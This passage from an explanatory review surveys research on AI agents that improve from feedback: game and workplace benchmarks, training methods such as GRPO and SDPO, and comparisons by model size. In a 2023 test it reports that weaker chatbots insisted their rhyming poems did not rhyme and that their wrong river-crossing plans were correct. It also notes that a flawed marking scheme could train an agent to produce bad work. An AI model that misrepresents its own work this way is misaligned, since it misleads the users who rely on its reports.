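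One run shows how a summary can mislead an agent. In the game GemForge, players combine gems to make more valuable ones. Opus 5 was using EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions between episodes. Opus 5 had tried only one combination of the more valuable gems, jade with opal, which produced worthless slag. The instructions for the fifth episode included a rule never to combine gems of that level or the next. This ruled out combinations Opus 5 had never tried, and its score stayed at 83 out of a possible 791 for the last three episodes.

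Agents can make the same mistake without EvoTest. In OpenCode, Opus 5 decided after a combination failed never to combine third-level gems, and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points. In both runs, the agent read the feedback correctly but drew too broad a conclusion from it, then stopped running the experiments that would have shown that conclusion was wrong.

An agent can also learn a rule but fail to use it well. In Haunted Inn, the player assigns guests to rooms without breaking hidden taboos. Opus 5 had written down the relevant taboos, but it placed guests one at a time and left no safe room for the last guest. In the next episode, it kept some rooms free for guests who had fewer options.

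### The same rules in a new setting

In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change from one episode to the next while the rules stay the same. Li and colleagues tested the effect of these changes by comparing those games with versions in which the agent replayed an identical game ten times. They measured learning as the average rise in score per episode.

Six of the seven models tested in OpenCode learned more slowly when the details changed. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 4.90 points per episode to 2.23, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 4.49 to 2.34. Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. Qwen 3.8 Max learned slightly faster with changing details, though its comparison covers nine games instead of ten.

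The models probably improved faster in the identical games partly because they remembered particular answers, as the Reflexion agent remembered which desk had the lamp. Sonnet 5 learned fastest of the seven models in the identical games, but Opus 5, Qwen 3.8 Max, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all overtook it when the details changed. A test that repeats the same task can therefore rank models differently from one in which they must apply a rule to something new.

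The game Poisoner shows the difference between the two. The player serves dishes to a king and has to work out his tastes from what he accepts. In three episodes of one run, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, although the king had accepted some of these dishes and rejected others. In another run, Opus 5 worked out a combination of five features that the king liked, and repeatedly scored 100 by choosing dishes with that combination from new menus.

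### How agents compare with people

Li and colleagues also paid college students to play, with 21 to 30 people per game. Averaged across games, the best player's best score was 84.3, slightly above the 81.8 of the best agent, Opus 5 in the harness Claude Code. The average over all participants was 43.6, lower than that of every model in OpenCode except GPT-5 Mini.

The first comparison favours people, because it compares the best of more than 20 players, chosen separately for each game, with an agent's average over three runs. Other conditions favoured the agents, since those in OpenCode and Claude Code could write programs to analyse the games and the students could not.

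People did explore more than the agents. In the games that stayed the same, Li and colleagues compared the three best players of each game with Opus 5 agents that used the simpler memory methods. The similarity between the actions in one episode and the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.54 for people and 0.66 for the agents. When a score had just dropped, people went on to beat their own record in the following episode in 33% of cases, and the agents did so in 22%. This second difference is uncertain because people had only 39 such drops.

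Newer models may have narrowed the gap. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of the board game Earthborne Rangers, and that they improved almost as much as people did. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs this test, uses the better of an agent's last two scores as its main result and tells the agent that earlier playthroughs don't count. An agent can therefore try a risky plan early without lowering its main result, which may encourage the exploration that agents often neglected in the text games.

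### Workplace tasks with a second chance

Games give quick and consistent feedback, which office work often lacks. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 120 professional tasks, each divided into five levels. In one task, the agent works for a team that uses an old version of a processor design. It lists the differences from the latest version, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks the design's security, and then writes a notice of faults for customers. The agent must pass each level to reach the next, and levels it doesn't reach count as failures.

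The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness, each in two complete runs. In one run, the agent could submit its work once per level and received no diagnostic feedback. In the other, an agent that failed a level learned which broad category of the marking scheme it had failed, and could revise and submit once more. It did not see the individual criteria or the reference answers.

| Model and harness | Levels passed with one submission | Levels passed with feedback and a second submission | Change in points |
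|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 42.2% | 47.7% | +5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 27.0% | 40.2% | +13.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, Codex | 27.8% | 33.2% | +5.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Hermes-Agent | 25.3% | 33.7% | +8.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, Hermes-Agent | 25.7% | 26.7% | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Hermes-Agent | 21.8% | 27.3% | +5.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenClaw | 11.3% | 10.0% | −1.3 |
| GLM 5.3, OpenClaw | 6.2% | 11.5% | +5.3 |

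Sixteen of the 17 combinations improved, and the median gain across all 17 was 5.3 percentage points. Opus 5 in Claude Code passed the most levels, but even with feedback it completed all five levels of only 28 tasks.

The 5.3 points combine any learning from feedback with any benefit of a second submission, because no comparison group had a second submission without feedback. Passing one extra level also opens the next, so a single successful revision can add several levels to the total. Chance also affects the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro, in both of its harnesses, passed slightly fewer first levels in the run that allowed two submissions, although a second submission shouldn't make the first level harder.

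The agents kept their notes and skills from one task to the next, but the experiment doesn't show whether these helped. The researchers acknowledge that finding out would require a comparison in which the harness is reset before each task. With feedback, the median combination's pass rate rose from 55% of the second levels it reached to 80% of the fifth levels. But an agent reached a task's fifth level only after passing the first four, so the tasks where it got that far were probably the ones that suited it best.

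The feedback here depends more directly on human judgement than it does in the text games. Experts wrote the 16,125 marking criteria, and a language model checked each submission against them. Its verdicts on individual criteria matched those of human markers 96.9% of the time. But a level has about 27 criteria on average, and the agent must meet all of them. If the model wrongly rejected 3% of satisfied criteria, with each error independent of the others, more than half of flawless submissions would fail. The real errors may well be less frequent or concentrated in the same submissions, but a small error rate per criterion can still cause many correct submissions to be rejected.

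### Where the benchmarks agree and differ

Agents did better when they kept their experience on both benchmarks that included a condition without memory. The gain was 6.9 points on *EdgeBench*, where experience included unfinished work. In the text games, keeping raw histories raised the average score by 16.1 points for Kimi K3 and 11.6 for Opus 5. There is little unfinished work to carry from one game to the next, so the games are better evidence that the agents learned something. The long tasks are closer to real work and test whether improvement continues for hours.

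All three found that the harness affects the results. With Opus 5, Li and colleagues measured a learning gain of 27.1 points in Claude Code, 21.3 in OpenCode, and 11.4 with raw histories in the simpler harness. In *Continual Learning Exam*, six models with feedback passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. On 42 of the long tasks, letting Opus 4.8 keep five times as much text in its context raised its final score by 4.4 points. A poor result may therefore mean that the harness discarded or hid experience the model could have learned from.

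The model with the highest score was often not the one that improved most. Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest learning gain in the games but only the fourth-highest best score, and Sonnet 5 gained more than twice as much as Opus 5 from feedback on the workplace tasks. This may be partly because models with lower first scores have more room to improve, though GPT-5 Mini had both the lowest average score and the smallest learning gain in the games. Improving a lot on one kind of task evidently doesn't guarantee improving a lot on another, since Qwen 3.8 Max gained only one point on the workplace tasks in Hermes-Agent.

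The benchmarks also differed in how much feedback agents received. In the games, agents saw the consequences of each action. In the long tasks, they often got detailed scores, while in the workplace tasks they were told only the broad category of failure. This limited feedback may help explain why the workplace gains were small, but comparing the benchmarks can't show whether it does, because their tasks, models and measures also differ. A direct test has to vary the feedback on the same tasks, as *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) does with four types of feedback.

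## Training experiments: turning feedback into changed weights

In most of the experiments so far, anything the agent learned went into its prompt or its files. Training changes the model's weights instead, so the model can use a lesson without a reminder taking up space in the prompt. But training takes extra computation, and learning one task may make the model worse at others. People also can't read or delete a lesson in the weights as they can a note. A trained model may have memorised the answers to the tasks it practised, so results on tasks it never saw are the most informative.

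### Learning from a pass or a fail

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training then adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. Most of the experiments below use or compare themselves with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which makes several attempts at the same task and compares each reward *r* with the group's average. The difference is the attempt's *advantage*:

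A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose two of eight attempts at a program pass its tests, and a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one −0.25. Training makes every token of the passing programs more likely and every token of the failing ones less likely, even in lines that were correct. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even if each failure came with a detailed error message.

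### Rereading an attempt with the feedback in view

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, found a way to train on the error messages themselves. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), uses one model in two roles. The student sees only the question and writes an answer. The teacher is the same model with the feedback added to its prompt. It doesn't write a new answer, but goes through the student's answer token by token and works out how likely each possible next token is now that it has the feedback. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing this loss:

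L(θ) = Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ stopgrad π_θ(· | x, f, y_<t) )

Here *x* is the question, *f* the feedback, y_<t the part of the answer before position *t*, and π_θ the model's probabilities for the next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. With the "stopgrad", each update changes only the student's side. Without it, training could also reduce the difference by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

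This amounts to reinforcement learning with a separate advantage for every possible token ŷ at every position:

A_t(ŷ) = log [ π_θ(ŷ | x, f, y_<t) / π_θ(ŷ | x, y_<t) ]

The advantage is positive for tokens that the feedback makes more likely and negative for tokens it makes less likely. In one example, the model has to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It answers with "range(1, n + 1)", which is correct because Python's ranges stop just before their second number. The feedback is "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the model assigns most tokens in its original answer about the same probability as before, but the "+ 1" becomes much less likely. If its probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1 (invented numbers), its advantage would be log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. Training would change the end of the range and leave the rest of the function alone.

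The main test used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6, a benchmark of contest-style tasks. The model, Qwen3-8B, received LeetCode-style messages with details such as the type of error and the input that caused it. If another attempt in the same group had passed, the teacher saw that solution instead. SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. SDPO's advantage shrank on smaller models, and GRPO did better on one of them.

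People prepared the problems and tests, but nobody marked individual programs. Training and evaluation used the same problems. Programs ran against half of each problem's tests during training and all of them for the final score. The 48.8% therefore mainly measures how well the model learned these particular problems. This makes the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4's 40.5% on the public leaderboard unfair, but the comparison with GRPO is fair because both methods trained under the same conditions.

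Hübotter and colleagues also varied what the teacher saw:

| Added to the teacher's prompt | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Output from running the program | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| One of the model's own passing solutions | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

For both kinds of feedback, the trained student was more accurate without feedback than the original model was with it, so training did more than copy into the weights what a good prompt could already achieve. Showing the teacher the failed attempt made results worse. The teacher's programs then produced the same output as the failed one 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the teacher hadn't seen the attempt. Agents that retry with their old work in the prompt may have the same problem.

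Feedback helps even when every token in an answer gets equal credit, as in GRPO. SDPO still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged its advantages over each answer. When the teacher changed as fast as the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1% before training broke down, compared with 48.8% for a teacher frozen at the original weights.

On science questions and tool-use tasks the model hadn't practised, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, although GRPO did better in biology. These tasks had no error messages, so the only feedback was a successful attempt at the same question. Attempts were judged against an answer key, so these results depend on human labels.

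The researchers also compared the method directly with retrying, on nine programming problems so hard that 64 independent attempts by Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of producing even one success. Each run allowed up to 2,750 attempts at a problem. Independent attempts found a solution in 41.5% of runs, and attempts with earlier feedback in the prompt found one in 35.6%. When the model trained on the feedback as it went, it found one in 53.2%. Nine problems are few, and training used extra computation, but feedback that didn't help in the prompt did help when it changed the weights. GRPO could not have started learning on these problems until an attempt had passed.

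### Training the reflection

Unlike SDPO, *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) asks the model to say what went wrong and trains it to write better reflections. When an attempt fails, the model writes a short reflection explaining why and tries again with the reflection in its prompt. If the second attempt succeeds, GRPO rewards only the reflection's tokens, not the answer's, because the aim is to teach the model to reflect in general rather than to do the task.

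One task was Countdown, a number puzzle. For example, the model must make 76 from 4, 73, 4 and 23, using each number once, and 4 × (4 × 23 − 73) is a solution. Software can check an answer by doing the arithmetic, without an answer key. The other task was to turn a request into a correctly formatted call to a software tool. The check required an exact match with a stored answer, so training on this task used labels. The table gives accuracy on separate test questions after one try, and after a second try at the questions the model first got wrong.

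| Model and task | Untrained, one try | Untrained, two tries | Trained, one try | Trained, two tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-1.5B, tool calls | 32.6% | 34.8% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Qwen-2-7B, tool calls | 66.4% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 6.0% | 10.2% | 34.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Countdown | 31.7% | 38.0% | 41.6% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 2.2% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 17.8% |

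After training, the 7B model slightly outperformed an untrained model ten times its size on tool calls (77.3% against 76.6%, both with two tries). But much of the improvement came on the first try, before the model had written any reflection. On average, the trained models' first-try accuracy rose by 7.8 points on tool calls and 12.3 on Countdown. The gain from reflecting and trying again grew less, from 3.5 to 4.7 points on tool calls and from 4.8 to 8.6 on Countdown (all calculated from the published results).

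Bensal and colleagues suggest that training on reflections improved the models' reasoning in general. The models may instead have learned the task itself, since a reflection on a failed puzzle can contain advice about that kind of puzzle. The published results don't include two comparisons that would help settle this, one with a model trained in the ordinary way on its answers and one with a blind second try without a reflection.

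The method also failed in several cases. Models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters could barely answer or reflect, so the researchers left them out of the results. The averages above therefore cover only models that already had some ability. Phi-3.5-mini learned tool calls but struggled with Countdown, and Llama-3.2-3B improved on Countdown but couldn't learn to correct its tool calls.

*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* trained only the reflector, the model that rewrites the acting model's instructions for future tasks. The reflector read three or five recorded episodes and wrote several candidate sets of instructions. The acting model then replayed the same episodes under each set, and its success rate was the reflector's reward. At test time there were no replays, and each new batch contained different tasks.

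Both models started as Qwen2.5-7B. To prevent the reflector from memorising good instructions for each kind of task, the researchers tested it on kinds it hadn't trained on. In ALFWorld, it trained on tasks such as heating an object and putting it away, and was tested on cooling objects and on placing two objects. In one reflection, it noted that the agent didn't know how to cool things, and the new instructions were to try the fridge.

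With three episodes per batch, the acting model's success on cooling tasks was 13.3% with the original instructions, 42.4% with instructions from an untrained reflector and 49.2% with instructions from the trained one. On tasks with two objects, the figures were 27.7%, 34.6% and 42.5%. The trained reflector also did better on unfamiliar tasks in MiniHack, a set of small grid-based games, except on the hardest task, Zap, where it reached 14.1% and the untrained reflector 18.8%. With five episodes per batch, the trained reflector did better on Zap too.

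The rise from 13.3% is partly due to selection. In each run, the reflector wrote ten sets of instructions, and the researchers reported the best score any of them achieved on a fixed set of test tasks. Both reflectors had this advantage, so the difference between their scores is better evidence than the rise itself. A deployed agent would need some other way to choose among its instructions.

Transfer to a different set of games had mixed results. A reflector trained on MiniHack with batches of five beat the untrained one on four of ALFWorld's six task types, and nearly doubled success at heating objects, from 21.9% to 40.6%. A reflector trained with batches of three did worse than the untrained one on all six. The researchers suggest that small batches more often contained no successes, which left GRPO with no training signal. All rewards came from the games' own checks for success. People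 had defined the goals but hadn't written any example reflections.

Some training of this kind depends on other models. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to recover when its tools return errors. The researchers ran nine models on the same tasks, compared successful attempts with failed ones, and turned the differences into 1,170 recovery rules. Qwen3-8B then resumed its own failed attempts with a relevant rule in the prompt. The researchers kept only the continuations that passed an automatic check, and removed the rule from the prompt before training on them. No human graded the attempts, but some of the nine models were much larger than Qwen3-8B, so the agent wasn't learning only from its own experience.

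### Learning from what happens next

All these methods need some sign of success during training, and many websites don't provide one. A form may seem to go through even if the agent filled in half of it wrongly. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* trains an agent on the results of its own actions instead of rewards, starting from recorded expert demonstrations. At each step, the agent proposes several other actions, tries them and records what happens.

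The researchers tested two ways of using these records. In the first, which they call implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the next state s′ from the current state s and the action a:

L = −Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a)

For example, it might learn to predict the error message that appears after it enters an invalid date on a flight-booking site. It then trains on the expert's actions as usual. In the second, the model compares the result of its own action with the result of the expert's action and writes an explanation *c* of why the expert's was better. Training teaches it to produce the explanation and then the expert's action a*:

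L = −Σ log p_θ(c, a* | s)

In an example from WebShop, the customer has a budget of $20. The expert clicks on a blue shirt for $15 and the agent proposes a red one for $30. According to the explanation, the red shirt matches the preferred colour but exceeds the budget.

Both methods beat imitation of the experts on all eight benchmarks and with all three models in the main experiment. For Llama-3.1-8B, success on WebShop rose from 47.3% with imitation to 58.6% with prediction and 58.2% with explanations. On TravelPlanner, where the agent must plan a trip within constraints, it rose from 17.2% with imitation to 25.0% with prediction and 32.2% with explanations. The gains also held in unfamiliar settings. On ALFWorld's out-of-domain tasks, success was 63.3% with imitation and 78.1% with prediction.

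A control experiment suggests that the model improved because it saw the results of its own actions. In the control, the model explained the experts' actions without trying any alternatives. Training on those explanations gave a success rate of 25.0% on WebShop, well below plain imitation. The researchers think this is because the explanations could contain invented facts.

The method reduces the need for human demonstrations but doesn't remove it. It beat imitation of the full set with an eighth of the demonstrations on WebShop and half on ALFWorld. The experts also do the judging. When the agent writes an explanation, it already knows which action is supposed to be better, so it never has to decide whether its own work succeeded.

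*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* uses neither demonstrations nor rewards. It trains the model to predict the environment's reply to each action and combines this with SDPO, which gives the teacher the same reply as a hint. With Qwen3-8B, the combined method beat SDPO alone by 6.4 points on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, and by 10.7 points on AppWorld. It also beat GRPO, which did receive rewards, by 4.1 and 3.6 points respectively.

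SDPO alone did worse than GRPO on both benchmarks, the reverse of the result on programming problems. One likely reason is the difference in feedback. A failed test shows that a program is wrong and often where, while a tool's reply may confirm only that the agent cancelled an order, not that the customer wanted it cancelled. Predicting such replies can still teach the model how the tools behave.

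### Rewarding partial progress

Another way to learn from failures is to reward attempts that got further than others. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, had the agent review each attempt and estimate what share of the task it had completed, as a score φ between 0 and 1. The agent receives a bonus if this score is higher than Φ, the best average success rate that any earlier group of its attempts achieved on the same task:

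bonus = max(φ − Φ, 0)

Suppose the agent's best success rate so far in any group of attempts at a shopping task is 25%, so Φ is 0.25. It now finds the right product but buys the wrong colour, and estimates that it completed 60% of the task. Although the attempt failed, it earns a bonus of 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. As the agent improves, Φ rises, and the same partial success eventually earns no bonus.

The method adds this bonus to the environment's own reward for success, so it still depends on a check that people built. The agent also writes and stores a lesson after each attempt. During training, half of the attempts on each task have stored lessons in the prompt.

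With Qwen-2.5-7B, success rose from 77.3% with GRPO to 95.6% on ALFWorld, from 66.9% to 82.3% on WebShop and from 11.2% to 38.3% on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Tests on WebShop show where some of the gain came from:

| Training method | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9% |
| GRPO with rewards added up differently over the steps | 74.7% |
| The same, plus the bonus for partial progress | 79.7% |
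| The same, plus lessons chosen by similarity, no bonus | 70.1% |
| The same, plus lessons chosen by a better rule, no bonus | 78.6% |
| Bonus, better-chosen lessons and trained reflection | 82.3% |

About half of the 15-point gain over GRPO came from a change in how the rewards were added up, which is unrelated to reflection. The agent's estimates of its own progress added about another five points. When the researchers replaced those estimates with the environment's success-or-failure signal, that gain almost disappeared (75.0%), so the estimates did contain information that the signal lacked. Each figure is an average of three runs that often differed by two or three points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

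Stored lessons lowered the agent's success rate when it retrieved them by task similarity alone. They raised it when the retrieval rule also favored lessons that had been useful before or had rarely been used. Training moved most of the benefit into the weights, and the best version of the agent still succeeded 77.1% of the time without access to its lessons during the test.

The agent's judgement also needed training. In one version, the researchers did not train the agent's ability to reflect, and its judgements became steadily less accurate as it got better at the task, even though its prompt included the true outcome. In the other version, they trained the agent to judge itself by rewarding it when its prediction of success or failure matched the environment's feedback. The accuracy of its judgements dipped at first and then recovered.

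### One evaluated attempt per task

In most of these experiments, the agent can attempt the same task many times and have each attempt evaluated. An assistant at work usually can't, because a user who has commented on one report won't review several more versions of it. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what an agent can learn from one evaluated attempt per task.

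Self-Rewarded Exploration saves a copy of the files before the agent starts. The agent does the task once, delivers the result and receives a score and a written comment. Later, when the computer is free, the agent makes seven more attempts, each in a separate copy of the saved files. A frozen copy of the original model uses the delivered work and the user's feedback to write a marking scheme, then marks each extra attempt three times and keeps the middle score. GRPO trains the agent on these scores.

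The model scores its own work too high, but this doesn't change the advantages in GRPO if the error is the same for every attempt, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score. Suppose three attempts deserve 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the model gives them 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The advantages are −0.2, 0 and 0.2 in both cases. If the group also included a delivered attempt that the user fairly scored at 0.5, that score would be above the true average but below the inflated one, and training would discourage the attempt. Tan and colleagues therefore leave the user's score out of the group.

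Scoring errors matter when they differ between attempts. If these errors never exceed ε, choosing the highest-scoring of several attempts is guaranteed to beat a single attempt on average when the best attempt is expected to be more than 2ε better than a typical one. This guarantee doesn't help if the marking scheme consistently approves one kind of bad work, and training could then teach the agent to produce it.

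The researchers built 3,800 practice tasks and 400 test tasks, with the test tasks split evenly between AI research and office work. They trained a small model, Gemma4-E4B-IT, and compared it with agents that learned in other ways. The "live gain" is the average improvement over an agent that never learns, measured as the tasks arrive.

| How the agent learns | Research: live gain | Research: new tasks | Office: live gain | Office: new tasks |
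|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't learn | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
| Writes reusable skills, weights fixed | −1.1 | 26.9 | −6.5 | 40.9 |
| Retrieves successful cases, weights fixed | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| Trains on the delivered attempt only | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| Trains on seven extra self-marked attempts | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

Extra attempts helped even though nobody evaluated them. Doubling the training on the delivered attempts used a similar amount of computation but gave worse results. SDPO also did worse when it trained on the same seven attempts. But on new office tasks, retrieving old cases did almost as well as changing the weights.

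The user's comments may matter less than the method's design suggests. In a shorter test on the research tasks, the researchers made the feedback misleading 80% of the time, and the agent still did better than one whose marking scheme came from the task description alone. Much of the useful information may have come from the delivered work, which the model could also see when it wrote the marking scheme.

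A language model with a hidden marking scheme played the user. Other models generated the tasks and marking schemes from research papers and company-style files, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. With real users, the score and comment on each delivered result would be a human label. The method would reduce these labels to one per task, and the agent would learn from the other seven attempts without any.

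## Comparing weaker and stronger models: is there a threshold?

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, an informal test compared how well it and weaker chatbots could correct themselves. The test included the problem on which GPT-4 replaced one wrong product with another, as well as a poem and a puzzle. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude had to write a poem that didn't rhyme, but all three poems rhymed. When asked whether its poem met the assignment, GPT-4 admitted that it didn't and wrote another with fewer rhymes. GPT-3.5 and Claude maintained that theirs didn't rhyme.

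The puzzle was to take a cabbage, a goat and a lion across a river in a boat with room for only one of them. In the usual version, the goat can't be left with either of the others, so it has to cross first. In this version, the lion couldn't be left with either of the others. GPT-4 still took the goat first. When questioned, it stated the changed rule correctly, then took the goat first again. The weaker chatbots insisted that their plans were right.

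So GPT-4 could recognise mistakes that the others missed, even when it couldn't fix them. But these were single conversations, and a model that is asked about an answer only when it is wrong may apologise without having noticed the mistake. GPT-4 did stand by its answers to some easy multiplications, which is weak evidence that it wasn't just apologising whenever it was asked.

In an appendix to their Reflexion paper, Shinn and colleagues call the ability to specify self-corrections "an emergent quality of stronger, larger models". Their evidence was that StarChat-beta, a weaker open model, solved 26% of the HumanEval programming problems both with and without Reflexion, averaged over eight trials. GPT-4 gained 11 percentage points with Reflexion on the same benchmark.

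The appendix also compares three OpenAI models on 100 HotPotQA questions, and those results don't fit the claim. In one set-up the agent searched Wikipedia, and in the other it received the relevant passages.

| Model and set-up | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion | Share of failures fixed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, searching | 30% | 55% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5, searching | 26% | 38% | 16% |
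| GPT-4, searching | 39% | 51% | 20% |
| text-davinci-003, given passages | 60% | 77% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5, given passages | 57% | 71% | 33% |
| GPT-4, given passages | 68% | 80% | 38% |

The oldest model, text-davinci-003, gained the most in both set-ups. GPT-4 had fewer failures left to fix, but it also fixed a smaller share of them. However, the agents retried only the answers that were wrong according to the answer key. The models never had to judge their own work and could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so these results could not have revealed a threshold for judging work or for preserving correct answers.

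### Why different products make a poor comparison

StarChat-beta and GPT-4 came from different developers, who trained them on different data. StarChat-beta may have failed because it wrote bad tests, misread the results, couldn't repair its programs or didn't follow the format of the prompts. It may also have fixed some programs and broken just as many others. The average score would be the same in each case, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

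The OpenAI comparison also can't show what happens in "larger" models, because the company had not published the sizes of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer comparisons are also hard to interpret. On *EdgeBench*, later models improved faster from feedback, but they were already better at programming.

A fairer test compares several sizes of one model family, because developers usually train these on similar data and in similar ways. Size here means the number of weights, so an 8B model has 8 billion. Larger models in a family are usually more capable, though not on every task.

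### Learning from feedback at different sizes

Hübotter and colleagues compared models of different sizes on the programming problems they had used to test SDPO, in which a model that has seen the feedback reassesses its own answer. Within the Qwen3 family, SDPO clearly beat GRPO, which uses pass-or-fail rewards, at 8B but had only a slight advantage in the smallest models, down to 0.6B. The researchers then looked in the older Qwen2.5 family for a model weak enough for SDPO to do worse than GRPO. SDPO still did better at 7B but did worse at 1.5B.

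Unlike GRPO, SDPO depends on how well the model can interpret feedback. When a program fails with a message such as "list index out of range", the teacher has to identify which parts of the program caused the error. A weak model may lower the probability of tokens that did not cause the error, and the student then learns the same mistake. GRPO gives a failed program a low reward whether or not the model can identify why it failed.

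The researchers also tried combining the two methods. GRPO's advantages are right on average but vary a lot from one set of attempts to the next, while SDPO's are biased but usually vary less. The combination is a weighted average:

A = λ · A_GRPO + (1 − λ) · A_SDPO

With λ set to 0.9, the mixture did significantly better than SDPO alone on the 0.6B model and slightly worse on the 8B model. One would expect this if the small model often misread its feedback and the larger one usually didn't. But the models also received different feedback, since each got messages about its own programs, and the weaker model probably makes different errors.

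SDPO was slightly ahead at 0.6B parameters in the newer model family but behind at 1.5B in the older one. Training evidently matters as well as size, so the results don't give a threshold in parameter count.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern using expert demonstrations instead of environment feedback. Only the teacher sees a demonstration of how to answer the question. They compared self-distillation with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the demonstration word for word. On chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with Qwen2.5-3B, but four points better with the 7B model and seven points better with the 14B model.

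The researchers attribute this to larger models being better at in-context learning. A good teacher has to take the idea from a demonstration and apply it in its own words. In a separate check on a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct tool call 42% of the time without a demonstration and every time with one. The researchers also read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found the reasoning valid in all of them.

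This experiment tests whether a model can use information in its prompt to do better, an ability an agent needs to improve without labels. It doesn't test improvement without labels directly, because a demonstration is a human label or something close to it. The experiment covers only three model sizes and one task, but the advantage grew with each increase in size.

### Predicting the gain before training

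If in-context learning is what matters, measuring it before training should predict how much a model will gain. He, Sieber and Saponati (2026) tested this in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, using SDPO-style training on LiveCodeBench. They measured the model's accuracy with and without extra information in its prompt, and the difference is the gap between teacher and student. They then trained the student for 50 steps and measured its improvement.

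They gave Qwen3-8B six kinds of prompt. One was a control with no extra information, and the others contained general encouragement to act as an expert, feedback from running the program, hints written by a model, or feedback together with a passing solution from the same attempt or another one. Across the six, the improvement was close to a straight line:

improvement ≈ 1.49 × gap − 0.003

If the extra information raises accuracy by 10 percentage points before training, this formula predicts that training will raise the student's accuracy by about 14.6 points. The student can gain more than the original 10 points because the teacher also improves during training. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from another family, the slope was 0.66, so the predicted gain would be about 7 points. The relationship was linear in both families, but a line fitted to one would give bad predictions for the other.

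The researchers then kept the kind of prompt fixed and compared Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters. The results also lay close to a line, with a slope of 1.51, and the larger models had larger gaps and larger gains. On this evidence, there is no sudden threshold. A model that can barely use the feedback in its prompt gains very little from training on it, and the gain grows in proportion to that ability.

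These lines rest on few data points. The size comparison has four, and the reported p-value for Olmo implies only three. He and colleagues also report a check that predicts each result from the others. Its scores are identical to those of the ordinary fits, although predictions for points left out of a fit are normally worse.

The gap may not measure how well a model understands feedback either. In the size comparison, the teacher's prompt could include a passing program from another of the model's attempts at the same problem. A larger model solves more problems, so its teacher's prompt can include a passing program more often. Its gap could therefore be wider even if it understood error messages no better than a small model. Comparing the sizes with error messages alone would help to show how much of the difference comes from understanding feedback.

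A small gap at the start doesn't always mean that training will fail. When Hübotter and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B one round of feedback on 19 hard programming problems, its success rate on the next attempt was zero for 15 of them. On one of these, the model failed in all 2,750 independent attempts and in another 2,750 with feedback in the prompt, but it found a solution after 321 attempts in one run of SDPO training. A model that can't solve a problem after one error message may still make progress by learning a little from each of several hundred.

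### Models that mark their own training data

In the experiments above, the feedback came from outside the model. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) instead gave models only a set of puzzles and their own judgments to learn from, with no tests, tools or answers. It is the clearest test within a single model family of whether a model can judge its own work well enough to learn from it, though it doesn't test environment feedback.

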